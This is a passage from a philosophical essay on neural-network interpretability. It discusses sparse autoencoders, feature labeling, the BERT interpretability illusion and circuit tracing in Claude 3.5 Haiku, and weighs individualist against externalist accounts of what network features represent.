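Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about networks by the evidence they need, using three levels from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their example is a chatbot that refuses harmful requests:

- **Association.** If a researcher can predict refusals from a layer's activations, she may say that the layer contains information about refusal. She may not say that the layer computes it.
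- **Intervention.** If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, she may say that this change affects refusal under the conditions she tested. She may not say that she has found *the* mechanism, or that the effect will survive new ways of tricking the model.
- **Counterfactual.** If the model complied with a particular harmful request, she may ask what change would have made it refuse that time. The answer need not apply to other requests.

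An engineer can test the simplest counterfactual claims about a network by rerunning a prompt with the same seed, changing one activation and seeing whether the model refuses, whereas a doctor cannot treat the same patient again from the same starting point. Joshi and colleagues think that counterfactual claims are largely unverifiable without controlled supervision, which seems too pessimistic for these simple cases. Their worry is more convincing when the claim concerns a concept. To find out whether the model would have refused if it had *recognized the request as harmful*, the engineer must first know which activations amount to that recognition.

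In a pilot study, researchers examined 186 claims in fifty papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They had to decide how strong a claim words like "encodes" make, and acknowledge that the papers may use such words by convention. So the figure is better evidence of loose wording than of wrong results.

Loose wording matters because results often fail to generalize. Joshi and colleagues cite model edits that stop working when the prompt is paraphrased, and predictors that fail on new kinds of data. They compare a researcher to someone with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetized. The filings look and weigh the same, and differ noticeably only near a magnet.

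Fodor's cross-context test would separate the filings because it includes contexts with magnets, but researchers can try only some contexts. So when a claim about a network fails on new prompts, this does not show that the network's causal powers depend on its prompts. The network may have had the same powers throughout, but the earlier prompts could not reveal them.

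## How researchers label network features and what their interventions test

Nobody has a short algorithm that describes most of what a large language model does, so researchers usually begin with its parts. They look for features, internal units that seem meaningful, and give each one a label such as "Rwanda", "sadness" or "Golden Gate Bridge". The evidence for a label comes largely from the network's activations and outputs, but the label usually names something in the world. If the labels are essential to the explanation, and if what they name depends on the network's surroundings, then researchers who intervene only on activations are relying on broad contents without saying so.

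Researchers usually extract the features, collect the inputs that activate each one most, have a person or a model write a label for it, and then change the feature's activation and watch the output. Facts about the world could affect any of these steps.

### Extracting the features

A single unit in a language model is usually hard to label because it responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, mention one suspected reason: a model may have to represent more concepts than it has units, and so spreads each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It reads a list of the model's activations, x, and turns it into a much longer list of feature activations, f, from which it tries to rebuild x:

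f = max(0, Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

Here E and D are tables of weights, b and c are lists of constants, and x̂ is the rebuilt list. A program runs the language model on a large collection of texts and adjusts the autoencoder to make the following quantity as small as possible on average:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² measures how badly the autoencoder rebuilds x. The sum of the feature activations is a penalty, which drives most of them to zero for any given input, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. Each feature has its own column in D, which is a direction in the space of the model's activations. (Designers usually keep the columns at a fixed length, since otherwise the autoencoder could escape the penalty by making them longer.)

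Suppose x is the pair (3, 4), and the autoencoder has features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild x exactly by giving the features the activations 3, 4 and 0, or 0, 0 and 5. The penalty is 7λ in the first case and 5λ in the second, so training favors the single feature.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic applied this method to the company's Claude 3 Sonnet model. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that their largest autoencoder had 34 million features, of which only about 100 were active at a time.

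The training objective does not specify concepts such as bridges or countries. The features researchers find depend on the network, the texts they choose and chance. An autoencoder trained on legal contracts would probably learn different directions from one trained on poems. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of the model Llama 3 8B, autoencoders with about 131,000 features shared only 30 percent of them.

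None of these further facts concerns what the texts are about. If researchers on Twin Earth had the same model file, the same texts and the same random starting weights, they would find the same features, whether or not the liquid in their lakes was water.

### Writing the labels

The researchers next run the model on many texts and list the passages that activate a feature most. This step also depends only on the network and the texts, but writing the label requires knowledge of the world. For example, if the top passages mention Houston, the Alamo and the Lone Star State, a reader must know what these have in common to write "Texas."

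Another language model may interpret the features. Claude interpreted those of Claude 3 Sonnet, and just under half of them seemed interpretable. Chalmers finds this method somewhat questionable, because whether a feature counts as a bridge feature then depends on Claude's judgment of whether a text or picture shows a bridge. He also points out that the inputs that activate a feature can leave it unclear what kind of feature it is. One feature is active when the model flatters its user, and the researchers labeled it "sycophancy". But a system can be sycophantic without having a concept of sycophancy, so the feature may reflect a trait of the model rather than something the model represents.

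In the last step, researchers intervene by changing a feature's activation. When they amplified the Golden Gate Bridge feature, Claude began to talk obsessively about the bridge. The experiment requires only a network, an input and a changed activation, although somebody has to recognize what the output is about.

Chalmers links these steps to two kinds of philosophical theory about content. According to information theories, a state represents what it carries information about in the relevant conditions. According to use theories, it represents whatever it directs further processing and behavior toward. Researchers in effect apply the first kind of theory when they label a feature by its top passages, and the second when they label it by the effects of amplifying it. The two methods can support different labels. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature also responds to other bridges,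 which suggests a broader label than its effect on the output does.

Yoav Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested for this kind of mismatch in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025). They changed feature activations and found that labels written from activating inputs often fail to capture how the features affect the output. Combining input-based and output-based descriptions gave the best results on tests of both. The top passages alone therefore give a researcher good evidence about when a feature is active but much weaker evidence about what it does.

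### One neuron, several labels

A label can also depend on which texts the researcher uses. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed this for BERT, an earlier language model from Google. Sparse autoencoders were not yet a standard tool for language models, so the researchers studied single units, or neurons, in BERT's last layer. They ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and listed the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most.

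In a set of Quora questions, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. In a set of Wikipedia sentences, they were about events with exact dates, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In novels, they included descriptions of characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who saw only one of these lists would have labeled the neuron confidently.

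Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were chosen at random or by BERT's activations. Both found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets for neurons, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. The patterns for a single neuron differed between collections of text, and each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. The annotators also found patterns in 27 of the 33 sets for randomly chosen directions. There is no reason to think that BERT uses a randomly chosen direction, so a clear pattern in the top sentences for a direction is poor evidence that BERT uses it.

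Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the fact that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and that each collection of sentences occupies its own region of activation space. The sentences farthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbors that resemble each other, and they differ between collections. The researchers found some directions along which particular words became steadily more common in several collections, and others where this happened in only one. They recommend testing a label on more than one collection.

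Testing the label on new sentences from the same collection would not reveal the problem. Suppose a reader has the label "questions about the meaning of songs" and must say whether each of 20 Quora sentences strongly activates neuron 221, when ten of them do. She might get all 20 right. If she is then given 20 Wikipedia sentences, ten of which strongly activate the neuron, she will find no questions about songs and answer that none of them do. She will get ten right, the number expected from random guessing.

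The road network could mislead researchers in the same way. The images that activate it most would mostly show cracks or shadows, depending on their source, or pen strokes if someone gave it scanned letters.

A change of label in an unchanged network does not by itself support Burge's anti-individualism, because Burge ties contents to the surroundings in which a state normally occurs, not to the dataset a researcher later examines. If the dataset determined what kind of state neuron 221 was in, the state would change kind whenever the researcher opened another dataset, just as Fodor's particles change kind when he turns over his dime. An individualist can treat each label as a claim about one range of inputs. For example, "Among Quora questions, neuron 221 is most active for questions about songs" is true of every copy of BERT.

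The result is more awkward for an information theory of content, which has to specify the inputs that count. Choosing the training data, the obvious option, doesn't solve the problem, because BERT's developers trained it on both Wikipedia and a large collection of books, and neuron 221 showed different patterns on Wikipedia sentences and on novels.

### The capital of the state containing Dallas

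Researchers have combined all four steps to trace how a model arrives at a particular answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer by first working out that Dallas is in Texas or by having memorized a similar sentence, and they wanted to know which it had done.

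The researchers extracted features with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A transformer alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks of units that process it at each word. The transcoder learns to reproduce these blocks' outputs from features that are mostly zero, so it can replace the blocks. As with a sparse autoencoder, its training balances error against a sparsity penalty. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

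The substitute is imperfect. Ameisen and colleagues tested transcoders on a smaller model, using prompts that the model got right with less than 80 percent confidence. When the largest transcoder replaced the blocks, the most likely next word matched the original model's on 50 percent of the prompts. This figure measures how well the features reproduce the model's behavior, not how accurate their labels are. To study a single prompt, researchers add back what the features miss as error terms, which nobody can interpret, and hold the attention fixed. The resulting diagram of which features affect which others is a hypothesis about the original model.

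For the Dallas prompt, Lindsey and colleagues read example texts for the features, labeled them and sorted related ones into groups by hand. The groups included "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Features in the "say" groups make a particular kind of output more likely. In the diagram, the "Dallas" group activates the "Texas" group, and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "say Austin". Another path runs from "Dallas" to "Austin" without passing through "Texas".

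The researchers fixed the labels and groups before testing them on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features lowered the activations of "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" lowered the activations of "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" about the same. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

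In the most informative test, the researchers traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of "California" features. On the Dallas prompt, they then suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on the shortcut, replacing the "Texas" features should have made no difference.

Swaps to other places could also change the answer, but some swaps to places that are not U.S. states needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features for such places fit less naturally into the mechanism for this prompt.

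Some of this evidence is weaker because the intervention method holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some effects on other features will match the diagram. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in the model's output. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are success cases.

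Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, a group from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations, report a similar mechanism in Google's small model Gemma-2-2B. The model activates "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, alongside shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. Others can run such experiments with *Circuit-Tracer* (2025), an open tool that its developers tested on models with up to 14 billion weights.

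The same group warns that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure. Other researchers found evidence that language models use a helix to add numbers, which resembles the circles in the small adding network. In the transcoder diagrams, addition looks instead like a lookup table, with features for particular combinations of inputs. So a researcher who labels each feature accurately may still miss the pattern the features form together.

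### Doing without "Texas"

Suppose a researcher replaces the label "Texas" on one group of features with T, and the label "California" on another with C. She describes T by the passages that activate it and by its effects. It is active in texts that mention Dallas, Houston and so on, and together with the "capital" features it makes "Austin" more likely.

She can still explain the experiment. Let f be a function that takes "Dallas" to T and "Oakland" to C, and let g take T to "Austin" and C to "Sacramento". The model computes g(f("Dallas")), and it also has a shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin". The swap replaces f("Dallas") with f("Oakland"), so g gives "Sacramento". This is an intervention on an intermediate variable, as in causal abstraction, and the variable's values don't have to be named after things in the world. The explanation mentions only words and internal states, so it is equally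 true of any duplicate of the model.

A follower of Egan would say that the label "Texas" is a gloss and that the theory consists of the features, their connections and the functions they compute. The fact that T is usually active in texts about Texas would belong to the theory's ecological component. Lindsey and colleagues come close to this view when they describe their short labels as rough interpretations that they use for convenience and that miss considerable detail.

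Egan's critics Mace and Roskies would probably point out that the researchers used the label's meaning to form the group before anyone could discard the label. The training objective picked out the individual features without reference to anything in the world, but the researchers chose features for the "Texas" group by looking for related meanings as well as similar roles in the diagram. Without that step there would have been no group to rename. A program could probably form much the same groups from overlaps in the passages that activate the features and in the features' effects. But nobody would have known that this grouping was worth trying without thinking about cities and states.

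The label also makes it easier to predict new cases. Someone who knows that T means Texas can use everything she knows about the state to guess that T will be active for "El Paso", and that asking for the largest city might lead to "Houston". A list of past passages and effects doesn't give her these predictions without a rule for extending it, and the shortest rule is "and other texts about Texas". An individualist can replace this with a rule about language, such as "texts where people use the word 'Texas' or names that often occur with it". This rule is clumsier but makes the same predictions, because the model only ever receives words.

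Such a rule is harder to find for the Golden Gate Bridge feature, since both photographs and sentences activate it. The words in a sentence and the pixels in a photograph have nothing obvious in common except that both represent the bridge. An individualist could say that both have the same effect on the model, but this only restates what the label was meant to explain. Or she could use a description like "a long red suspension bridge that people call the Golden Gate", which would also be true of a similar bridge on Twin Earth.

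Similarly, the category "not a U.S. state" predicts which swaps needed a stronger intervention, although the cause must lie in the weights. The category describes the world outside the network, but it conveniently summarizes differences that training left inside it. A researcher who used only internal descriptions would have to measure each case separately.

### Whether the labels are broad

On Williams and colleagues' first definition, a feature involves a correspondence between something inside the model and an external condition that the model uses in carrying out a task. They note that researchers use "feature" for both the internal component and the property of the input, and they recommend distinguishing the vehicle from its content. They hold that explanations in terms of features are representational, and that the content helps make sense of how the vehicles interact.

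This seems to mean that researchers combine internal interventions with external labels. But a content can be about the external world without being broad, as Segal's "thin dark mark" is. Williams and colleagues ask whether a feature's content is fixed by its relation to environmental inputs, outputs, training examples or other vehicles, and leave the question open. The answer matters because duplicates can differ in their training examples but not in the relations among their vehicles.

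Imagine that Twin Earth has a state that people there call "Texas", with a capital they call "Austin", and that its inhabitants have written exactly the same texts as people on Earth. If engineers there train a model in exactly the same way, they will get the same weights. Their researchers will find T and label it "Texas", meaning their own state. Every swap will give the same words on both planets.

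Therefore, no intervention can show that T represents Texas and not its twin. Interventions can show that "Texas" is a better label than "Oklahoma" or "the South", because those labels lead to different predictions about the effects. So if a researcher uses "Texas" to label a broad content, her experiments can't confirm the part of the label that distinguishes Texas from its twin.

Chalmers proposes three ways to deal with this. A researcher can use facts about the environment when she interprets a system, although she may not know in advance which facts are relevant, or may be unable to find them out. She can use only narrow content, which Chalmers thinks all mental states have in addition to their broad content. Or she can use environmental facts where she has them, and elsewhere replace names with descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here" for "water". He thinks such descriptions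 usually lose little explanatory power. For T, the description might be "the state that people around here call 'Texas'", which fits both planets.

The descriptions suit the Dallas case well, because they make the same predictions about words. But Chalmers counts a network's history among its "computational facts", along with its weights and activations, so his starting point is not strictly internal. Two networks with the same weights can have different histories, as the two with the single weight of 0.5 did. If history can affect content, Chalmers's project needs information about that history as well as a copy of the model.

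He also considers the objection that algorithmic facts are enough to predict everything an AI system does. He accepts that algorithmic explanations will often predict better, but thinks that explanations in terms of goals and beliefs can give reasons and capture generalizations. This is a good argument for labels, but not for broad ones, because narrow contents could also give reasons and capture generalizations.

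### Content from outside the network

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) think it is a mistake for researchers to look for content in a network's computations, for example by using feature visualization, a family of techniques for showing what parts of a network respond to. In their view, what an AI system's states are about is a matter of "environmental and sociological detail". They compare looking for content in a network to examining the atoms and threads of a dollar bill to find out what makes it valuable.

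Their main example is an imaginary network that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a credit score of 550. Nothing in its thousands of connections makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. To explain why it is one, they look to the system's causal history, which includes training on scores that human assessors gave other people.

Cappelen and Dever also argue that people have always explained their own decisions without knowing how their brains work, so we don't need to know a network's internal structure to explain what it does. The Dallas case is a good reason to resist the further conclusion, which they find tempting, that this knowledge is irrelevant. The correct answer, "Austin", doesn't show whether a model reasons through Texas or relies on a shortcut, but the interventions gave evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku does both.

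This does not refute their view about content. For names, they suggest that an internal state refers to the dominant source of the information associated with it. The texts that shaped T on Earth are mostly about Texas, so T would be about Texas, and its duplicate on Twin Earth would be about the other state. An externalist can use interventions to find out what T does and history to find out what T is about. The history then explains why the label is correct but adds nothing to the explanation of why the model answered "Austin" rather than "Sacramento".

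*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) rejects this defense. It describes Cappelen and Dever's view as "pure" externalism, on which only causal relations to the environment determine meaning, and argues that words also need a speaker's intentions, for example to resolve ambiguities. "Pure" may be too strong, since Cappelen and Dever's book allows that internal states help determine meaning. Interventions could sometimes help with the ambiguities. "Georgia" names both a country and a U.S. state, so if a feature that is active on the word makes a model give "Tbilisi" as the capital instead of "Atlanta", that is internal evidence that the word refers to the country. Whether such a feature amounts to an intention is a further question.

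Cappelen and Dever also discuss doing without content altogether. On this proposal, when a network trained on photographs of stop signs makes a light blink, people should treat the light as evidence of a stop sign without supposing that the network represents stop signs. Cappelen and Dever reply that training shows only that the network responds to some structural property S, which most of the positive examples had and most of the negative ones lacked. S may be too complicated for anyone to understand, and in new photographs it may appear without a stop sign or be missing when there is one. Two networks trained on the same examples can even respond to different properties. This is a reasonable warning about labels as well, but heeding it means finding out more about S, which is a matter of how the network computes.

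### Behavior across contexts

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, also doubt that internal evidence is enough, but they look to the model's behavior for the missing evidence. They propose studying what a model does across many kinds of conversation while varying its training and standing instructions, the prompts, the tools it can use and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. They think interpretability research is worth pursuing but not the largest part of the explanation.

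They borrow two analogies from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own. Researchers who applied electrical signals to the whole bodies of weakly electric fish learned a good deal about how the fish respond to each other. The researchers realized that prey produce more localized signals only by watching the fish catch prey, and they then found a separate mechanism for processing those signals.

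This proposal is closer to individualism than it may seem. Two copies of a model would behave alike in every conversation, so they would have the same causal powers by Fodor's cross-context test. But Friedman and Duede want to classify outputs as assertions, questions or challenges, so they would have to decide whether two copies that produce the same sentence in different places have asserted the same thing.

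Cappelen and Dever now hold that interpretability results are neither necessary nor sufficient for detecting mental states. In a further argument, which Friedman and Duede report, Cappelen and Dever imagine a module that constrains what a brain does without being directly involved in its neural circuits. Someone who studied only the firing of neurons would never find it. The worry seems weaker for an artificial network, because engineers can list everything that affects its output. A hidden module would have to be in the surrounding software, such as a filter that blocks certain answers, and engineers could inspect that too.

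Friedman and Duede's worry about researchers' preconceptions applies more directly. Their example is a network that predicts moves in the board game Othello from a list of earlier moves. To read off the state of the board, researchers trained probes, small separate models that predict some property from a network's activations. The results were very different when the probes classified the squares as "my turn" or "your turn" rather than black or white.

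Suppose a unit is at 1 when the player about to move holds a certain square, and at −1 when the opponent does. On black's turns, 1 means that the square is black, and on white's turns it means that the square is white. A probe that reads 1 as "black" is right only on black's turns, about half the time, while one that reads it as "mine" is always right. The network's activations thus fit one label better than the other, although both describe the same board.

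Sometimes the available inputs do not show which of several labels is right for a feature. For example, researchers have looked for a direction in language models that distinguishes true sentences from false ones. Friedman and Duede point out that other labels, such as "widely believed by experts", may fit nearly all the same sentences. If the test set consists of sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", a probe will do equally well under either label. To tell the labels apart, a researcher needs sentences on which most experts are wrong, and she has to learn the right answers from something other than expert opinion.

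## Explaining why behavior succeeds

An engineer can ask three questions about the network on the crew's road:

1. Why did the flag go up just now? The input was (0.9, 0.3, 0.9), which gave an activation of 0.4, and the threshold is 0.1.
2. Why does the network raise its flag when it does? It compares the middle pixel with its neighbors, so it flags any line that is darker than they are by more than 0.3.
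3. Why do its flags mostly lead the crew to cracks?

These questions are about an output, a pattern of behavior and a success. The weights and the input explain the output, and the weights explain the pattern. The weights don't explain the success, because copy B has the same weights but mostly leads the surveyors to shadows.

Suppose that the two roads differ more sharply than before. Of every 100 lines that the network flags on road A, where the crew works, 95 are cracks and 5 are shadows. On the surveyors' road B, 95 are shadows and 5 are cracks. People on either road can read a flag as "crack" or as "shadow", and the table gives the percentage of flags that are right:

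| | Flag read as "crack" | Flag read as "shadow" |
|---|---|---|
| Road A | 95% | 5% |
| Road B | 5% | 95% |

The pixel values, activations and flags are the same in all four cells, so whatever explains the difference between 95 percent and 5 percent lies outside the network. Anti-individualists and individualists both accept this. Anti-individualists want to include the outside facts in the description of the network's states, by saying that copy A's activation represents a crack, while individualists want to state those facts separately.

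### Actions described by what they are directed at

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke argued in the 1990s that much of what psychologists explain is relational. One can describe a woman's movement as straightening her arm by 36 centimeters or as reaching for a cup. The second description relates the movement to the cup, and it is hard to see how a state that has nothing to do with the cup could explain why she reached for *it*. The Oxford philosopher Timothy Williamson similarly argues in *Where Did It Come From?* (2022) that people normally describe the behavior they want explained in external terms. For example, they ask why a woman flipped a wasp out of the window, and a good answer is that she believed it could sting her.

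Peacocke used this to attack the view that computing involves no meanings. In a passage that Egan quotes in *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999), he says this view would leave "a massive mismatch between means and ends" in psychology. A psychologist wants to explain how someone comes to see a surface as sloping away from her. If the theory describes only how one meaningless state leads to another, it seems to explain the last state in the chain but not how she comes to see the surface that way. Peacocke proposed instead that some computations work out the content of a state from the contents of earlier states. Egan thinks Peacocke never explains how such a computation would work.

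Peacocke's point doesn't yet show that if the thing explained is relational, the explanation must be too. A woman becomes an aunt when her sister gives birth, and we can explain this completely without finding anything in the woman that changed.

### The burglar and the diamond

Williamson's best-known example, from *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000), is a burglar who spends all night ransacking a house despite the risk of being caught. Williamson thinks the best explanation is that the burglar knew there was a diamond in the house. Saying only that he had a true belief is a worse explanation, because he might have believed there was a diamond in the house only because he falsely thought it was under the bed. Then he would have looked there, found nothing and perhaps gone home. Since nobody can know something false, knowledge depends on the world as well as on the knower.

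*Reply to Holmen on Williamson* (2009) gives a case meant to show that knowledge isn't needed to explain the burglar's search. The burglar has an exact double who is just as convinced that there is a diamond in the house. A wildly improbable quantum event has made the double's belief false, so he doesn't know that there is a diamond there, but he searches in exactly the same way.

The double shows that conviction could produce the searching in the same way that knowledge does. But Williamson's claim is about which state, at the time of entry, best predicts an all-night search, and exact doubles are too rare to affect that. Magnus and Cohen (2003), in *Williamson on Knowledge and Psychological Explanation*, therefore challenge his claim about prediction, using another of his cases, in which a man knocks on your door and you hide. Williamson says that we can better predict whether the man will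 take offense from whether he *knows* you are in than from whether he has a true belief that you are.

Suppose you don't answer the door, and 95 of every 100 callers who know you are in take offense. Of 100 callers who truly believe you are in but don't know it, 40 reached the belief by a bad inference, notice the mistake while they wait, give up the belief, and leave without taking offense. Of the other 60, 57 take offense. Knowledge therefore predicts offense better than mere true belief does, by 95 percent to 57 percent. But 57 of 60 is also 95 percent, so callers who keep their true belief while they wait take offense as often as callers who know. Magnus and Cohen conclude that a true belief that will survive scrutiny explains the offense as well as knowledge does.

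This removes knowledge from the explanation, but the explanation still isn't narrow, because whether a belief survives depends partly on what its owner encounters. The burglar who expects a diamond under the bed will keep his belief all night if he never reaches the bedroom. In reply to a related worry, Magnus and Cohen say that the factors that will preserve a belief are already present at the start. That may be so, but the empty space under the bed is also present at the start, and it is not in the burglar's head. A strict individualist would have to describe what the burglar would do after each possible discovery, and separately describe what is in the house.

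The example also concerns a pattern of behavior rather than a success, since Williamson's explanation would be just as good if the police arrived before the burglar found anything.

### Correct representation and success

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea holds that "correct and incorrect representation explains successful and unsuccessful behavior" (quoted in Yetman 2025, *Representation in large language models*). On his account, a system's states represent things through relations that the system exploits. The relation may be a correlation, as between smoke and fire, or a structural correspondence, as between a map and a city. Success means producing an outcome that the system brings about reliably in varied conditions, and that natural selection, learning or the organism's survival has helped to stabilize. A state represents cracks if its relation to cracks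 explains how the system produces such an outcome.

The hand-set road networks have no such history, but we can add one. Suppose a program adjusts each copy's threshold according to feedback. Copy A's crew scores a flag as good if they find a crack, and copy B's surveyors do so if they find a shadow. On each road 95 of 100 flags score well, so the program leaves both thresholds at 0.1. The copies still have identical weights, but finding cracks has stabilized copy A's behavior and finding shadows has stabilized copy B's. On Shea's account, their activations should then have different contents. This history supports broad content much better than the fact that the copies are beside different roads.

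Yetman makes the idea of correlation more exact with mutual information, which measures how much one learns about one variable from another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

H(X) is the uncertainty about X, calculated like the semantic entropy of a model's answers, and H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose again that half the patches on each road are bare and that the network flags all the others. Let X be whether a patch contains a crack and Y whether the flag is up. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Although the activation is the same on both roads, the flag carries about 0.85 bits of information about cracks on road A and only about 0.03 bits on road B.

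A state can carry information about something without representing it. A map, for example, carries information about the ink supply at the printing works but doesn't represent it. Yetman therefore also requires that the system can exploit the information, that exploiting it enables robust behavior related to the thing represented, and that the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behavior.

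But Yetman rejects Shea's link between representation and success. Someone whose map of Toronto has its compass rose pointing the wrong way will get lost every time, yet he still has a map of Toronto. Shea could answer that a map's accuracy explains success only together with how its owner uses it. Here the map's accuracy even helps to explain the failure, since the traveler ends up exactly opposite to where he wanted to go.

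Yetman prefers to say that representations explain robust behavior, and uses an example from Shea in which a squirrel reaches a bird feeder from many starting points. An explanation in terms of muscles and nerves would differ for each route, but a goal and an inner map of the yard explain all the routes together. This is a strong argument for representations, but less clearly one for broad representations. If the owner takes the feeder indoors, an exact duplicate of the squirrel will run the same routes to a bare pole. The same inner map explains the routes in both cases, and the feeder's location explains why only one squirrel gets fed.

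### Explaining without doing the work

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit proposed an account of how a property can explain an effect without producing it. Suppose someone heats water in a closed glass flask until the flask cracks. A particular molecule hits a bond in the glass and breaks it. But the flask also cracked because the water was boiling. The temperature made it almost certain that *some* molecule would hit the glass hard enough, and if this one had not, another would have. In Jackson and Pettit's terms, the temperature "programs for" the crack. They applied this idea to broad content in 1988.

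The idea seems to fit successful behavior quite well. On road A, many inputs, such as (0.9, 0.3, 0.9) and (0.8, 0.1, 0.7), lead to correct flags, and the voltages differ each time. But whenever copy A's activation correctly represents a crack, the truck that follows the flag will find one, so correctness ensures the result without physically producing it.

One difficulty is that a property can ensure a result without explaining it. Water that is boiling on a Tuesday ensures that some molecule will break the glass, but the day explains nothing. What the activation represents seems just as irrelevant to why the flag was raised, since any activation of 0.4 would have raised it, whether or not it represented a crack. But the content does matter to the success, because if the flag had correctly reported a shadow, the crew would have made a wasted trip.

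The explanation of the success is also not very informative, because it is close to a conceptual truth that a correct report of a crack leads to a crack. Fodor made the same complaint about the link between thoughts of water and drilling for water. The reports are mostly correct because most thin dark lines on road A are cracks, and the crew would learn more from being told that.

### Stating the mechanism and the surroundings separately

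Egan thinks that facts like this belong in the explanation but not in the description of the state. She compares the behavior of an intelligent agent to the motion of a ball on a slope or a leaf in a storm. Since Galileo, physicists have explained such motions by specifying several factors independently and working out how they interact. If the interaction is too complicated to predict where the leaf will land, she regards this as an engineering problem, not a failure of the strategy. A theorist can leave the surroundings out of her description of a mechanism without ignoring them, because she still has to describe them elsewhere in the explanation.

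For the road networks, let c be the proportion of flagged lines on a road that are cracks. Flags that people read as "crack" are then right in a proportion c of cases, and flags that they read as "shadow" are right in a proportion 1 − c. Setting c to 0.95 and 0.05 gives all four cells of the table. The calculation also covers roads that are not in the table. If c is 0.6 on one of them, 60 percent of the "crack" readings and 40 percent of the "shadow" readings will be right.

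Egan values this kind of generality because it shows how a system would have behaved in different surroundings. The label "crack representation" doesn't show this, as an engineer would find if she still relied on it after someone moved copy A to road B.

Peacocke answered an earlier version of the argument. He agreed that individualistic states plus facts about the environment might explain how an organism interacts with its surroundings, but he wanted an explanation of why the organism is in states that are themselves defined by relations to its surroundings. Egan replies that this assumes relational facts need relational explanations at every level. On her view, once a theorist has explained how a state arises and what it normally varies with, there is no further fact about representing to explain. She adds that nobody expects physicists to preserve the categories of everyday physics.

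In 1999, however, she still gave content a larger part in explaining success than she did later, writing that one must interpret a device's states as representing the scene to understand it as vision. In a later passage that Heemskerk quotes, she says that the theory without the gloss is "sufficient to explain the system's success (and occasional failure)". The later view seems better for the road networks, since the proportion c already does everything the interpretation was supposed to do.

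### Whether the two parts always come apart

Williamson's argument that even belief is "prime" might block the individualist's strategy. He calls a mental state prime if being in it does not amount to meeting two independent conditions, one internal and one external. In one of his examples, tigers live in the mountains and lookalikes called schmigers live in the jungle. A woman has met both but remembers only the animals in the mountains, so her belief that "tigers" growl is about tigers. In a second world the animals have changed places and she remembers only the ones in the jungle, so her belief is again about tigers. A third case combines her memories from the first world with the animals' locations in the second. She remembers only the animals in the mountains, which are now schmigers, so she has no belief about tigers.

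The same thing can happen in a network. Suppose one unit responds to narrow dark lines and another to wide ones. On one road the cracks are narrow and the shadows wide, and on another it is the other way round. The narrow unit then signals a crack on the first road and a shadow on the second, while the wide unit does the reverse. So no separate lists of inner conditions and roads will pick out the cases in which the network signals a crack.

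Magnus and Cohen think this doesn't undermine the usual ways of dividing belief into parts. On those accounts, someone believes that tigers growl if she has an inner representation that plays the right role in her thinking and *that same representation* means that tigers growl. Because both conditions concern the same representation, one can't freely combine the first from one possible world with the second from another.

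This works for the network too. It signals a crack when the active unit responds to the width that cracks have on that road. An individualist can give this explanation, but she has to look inside the network to learn which facts about the road matter. This fits Egan's theory, which includes correlations between particular internal states and things in the world.

### The same models with different users

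Engineers often find that a network's reliability changes when people use it in a new setting. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), Andrew Bean and colleagues measured this in three language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. They wrote ten medical scenarios and asked the models directly what was wrong and what the patient should do. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. The researchers then gave the scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom consulted one of the models while the others used any source they liked. Those who used a model named a relevant condition in less than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than the others.

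The first figure is about a model's answer and the second about the answer of someone who consulted it, but both matter to anyone who wants to know whether a model is a reliable source of medical advice. The models were the same in both settings, but their inputs and the use people made of their replies differed, since people often left out symptoms and did not always adopt a correct suggestion.

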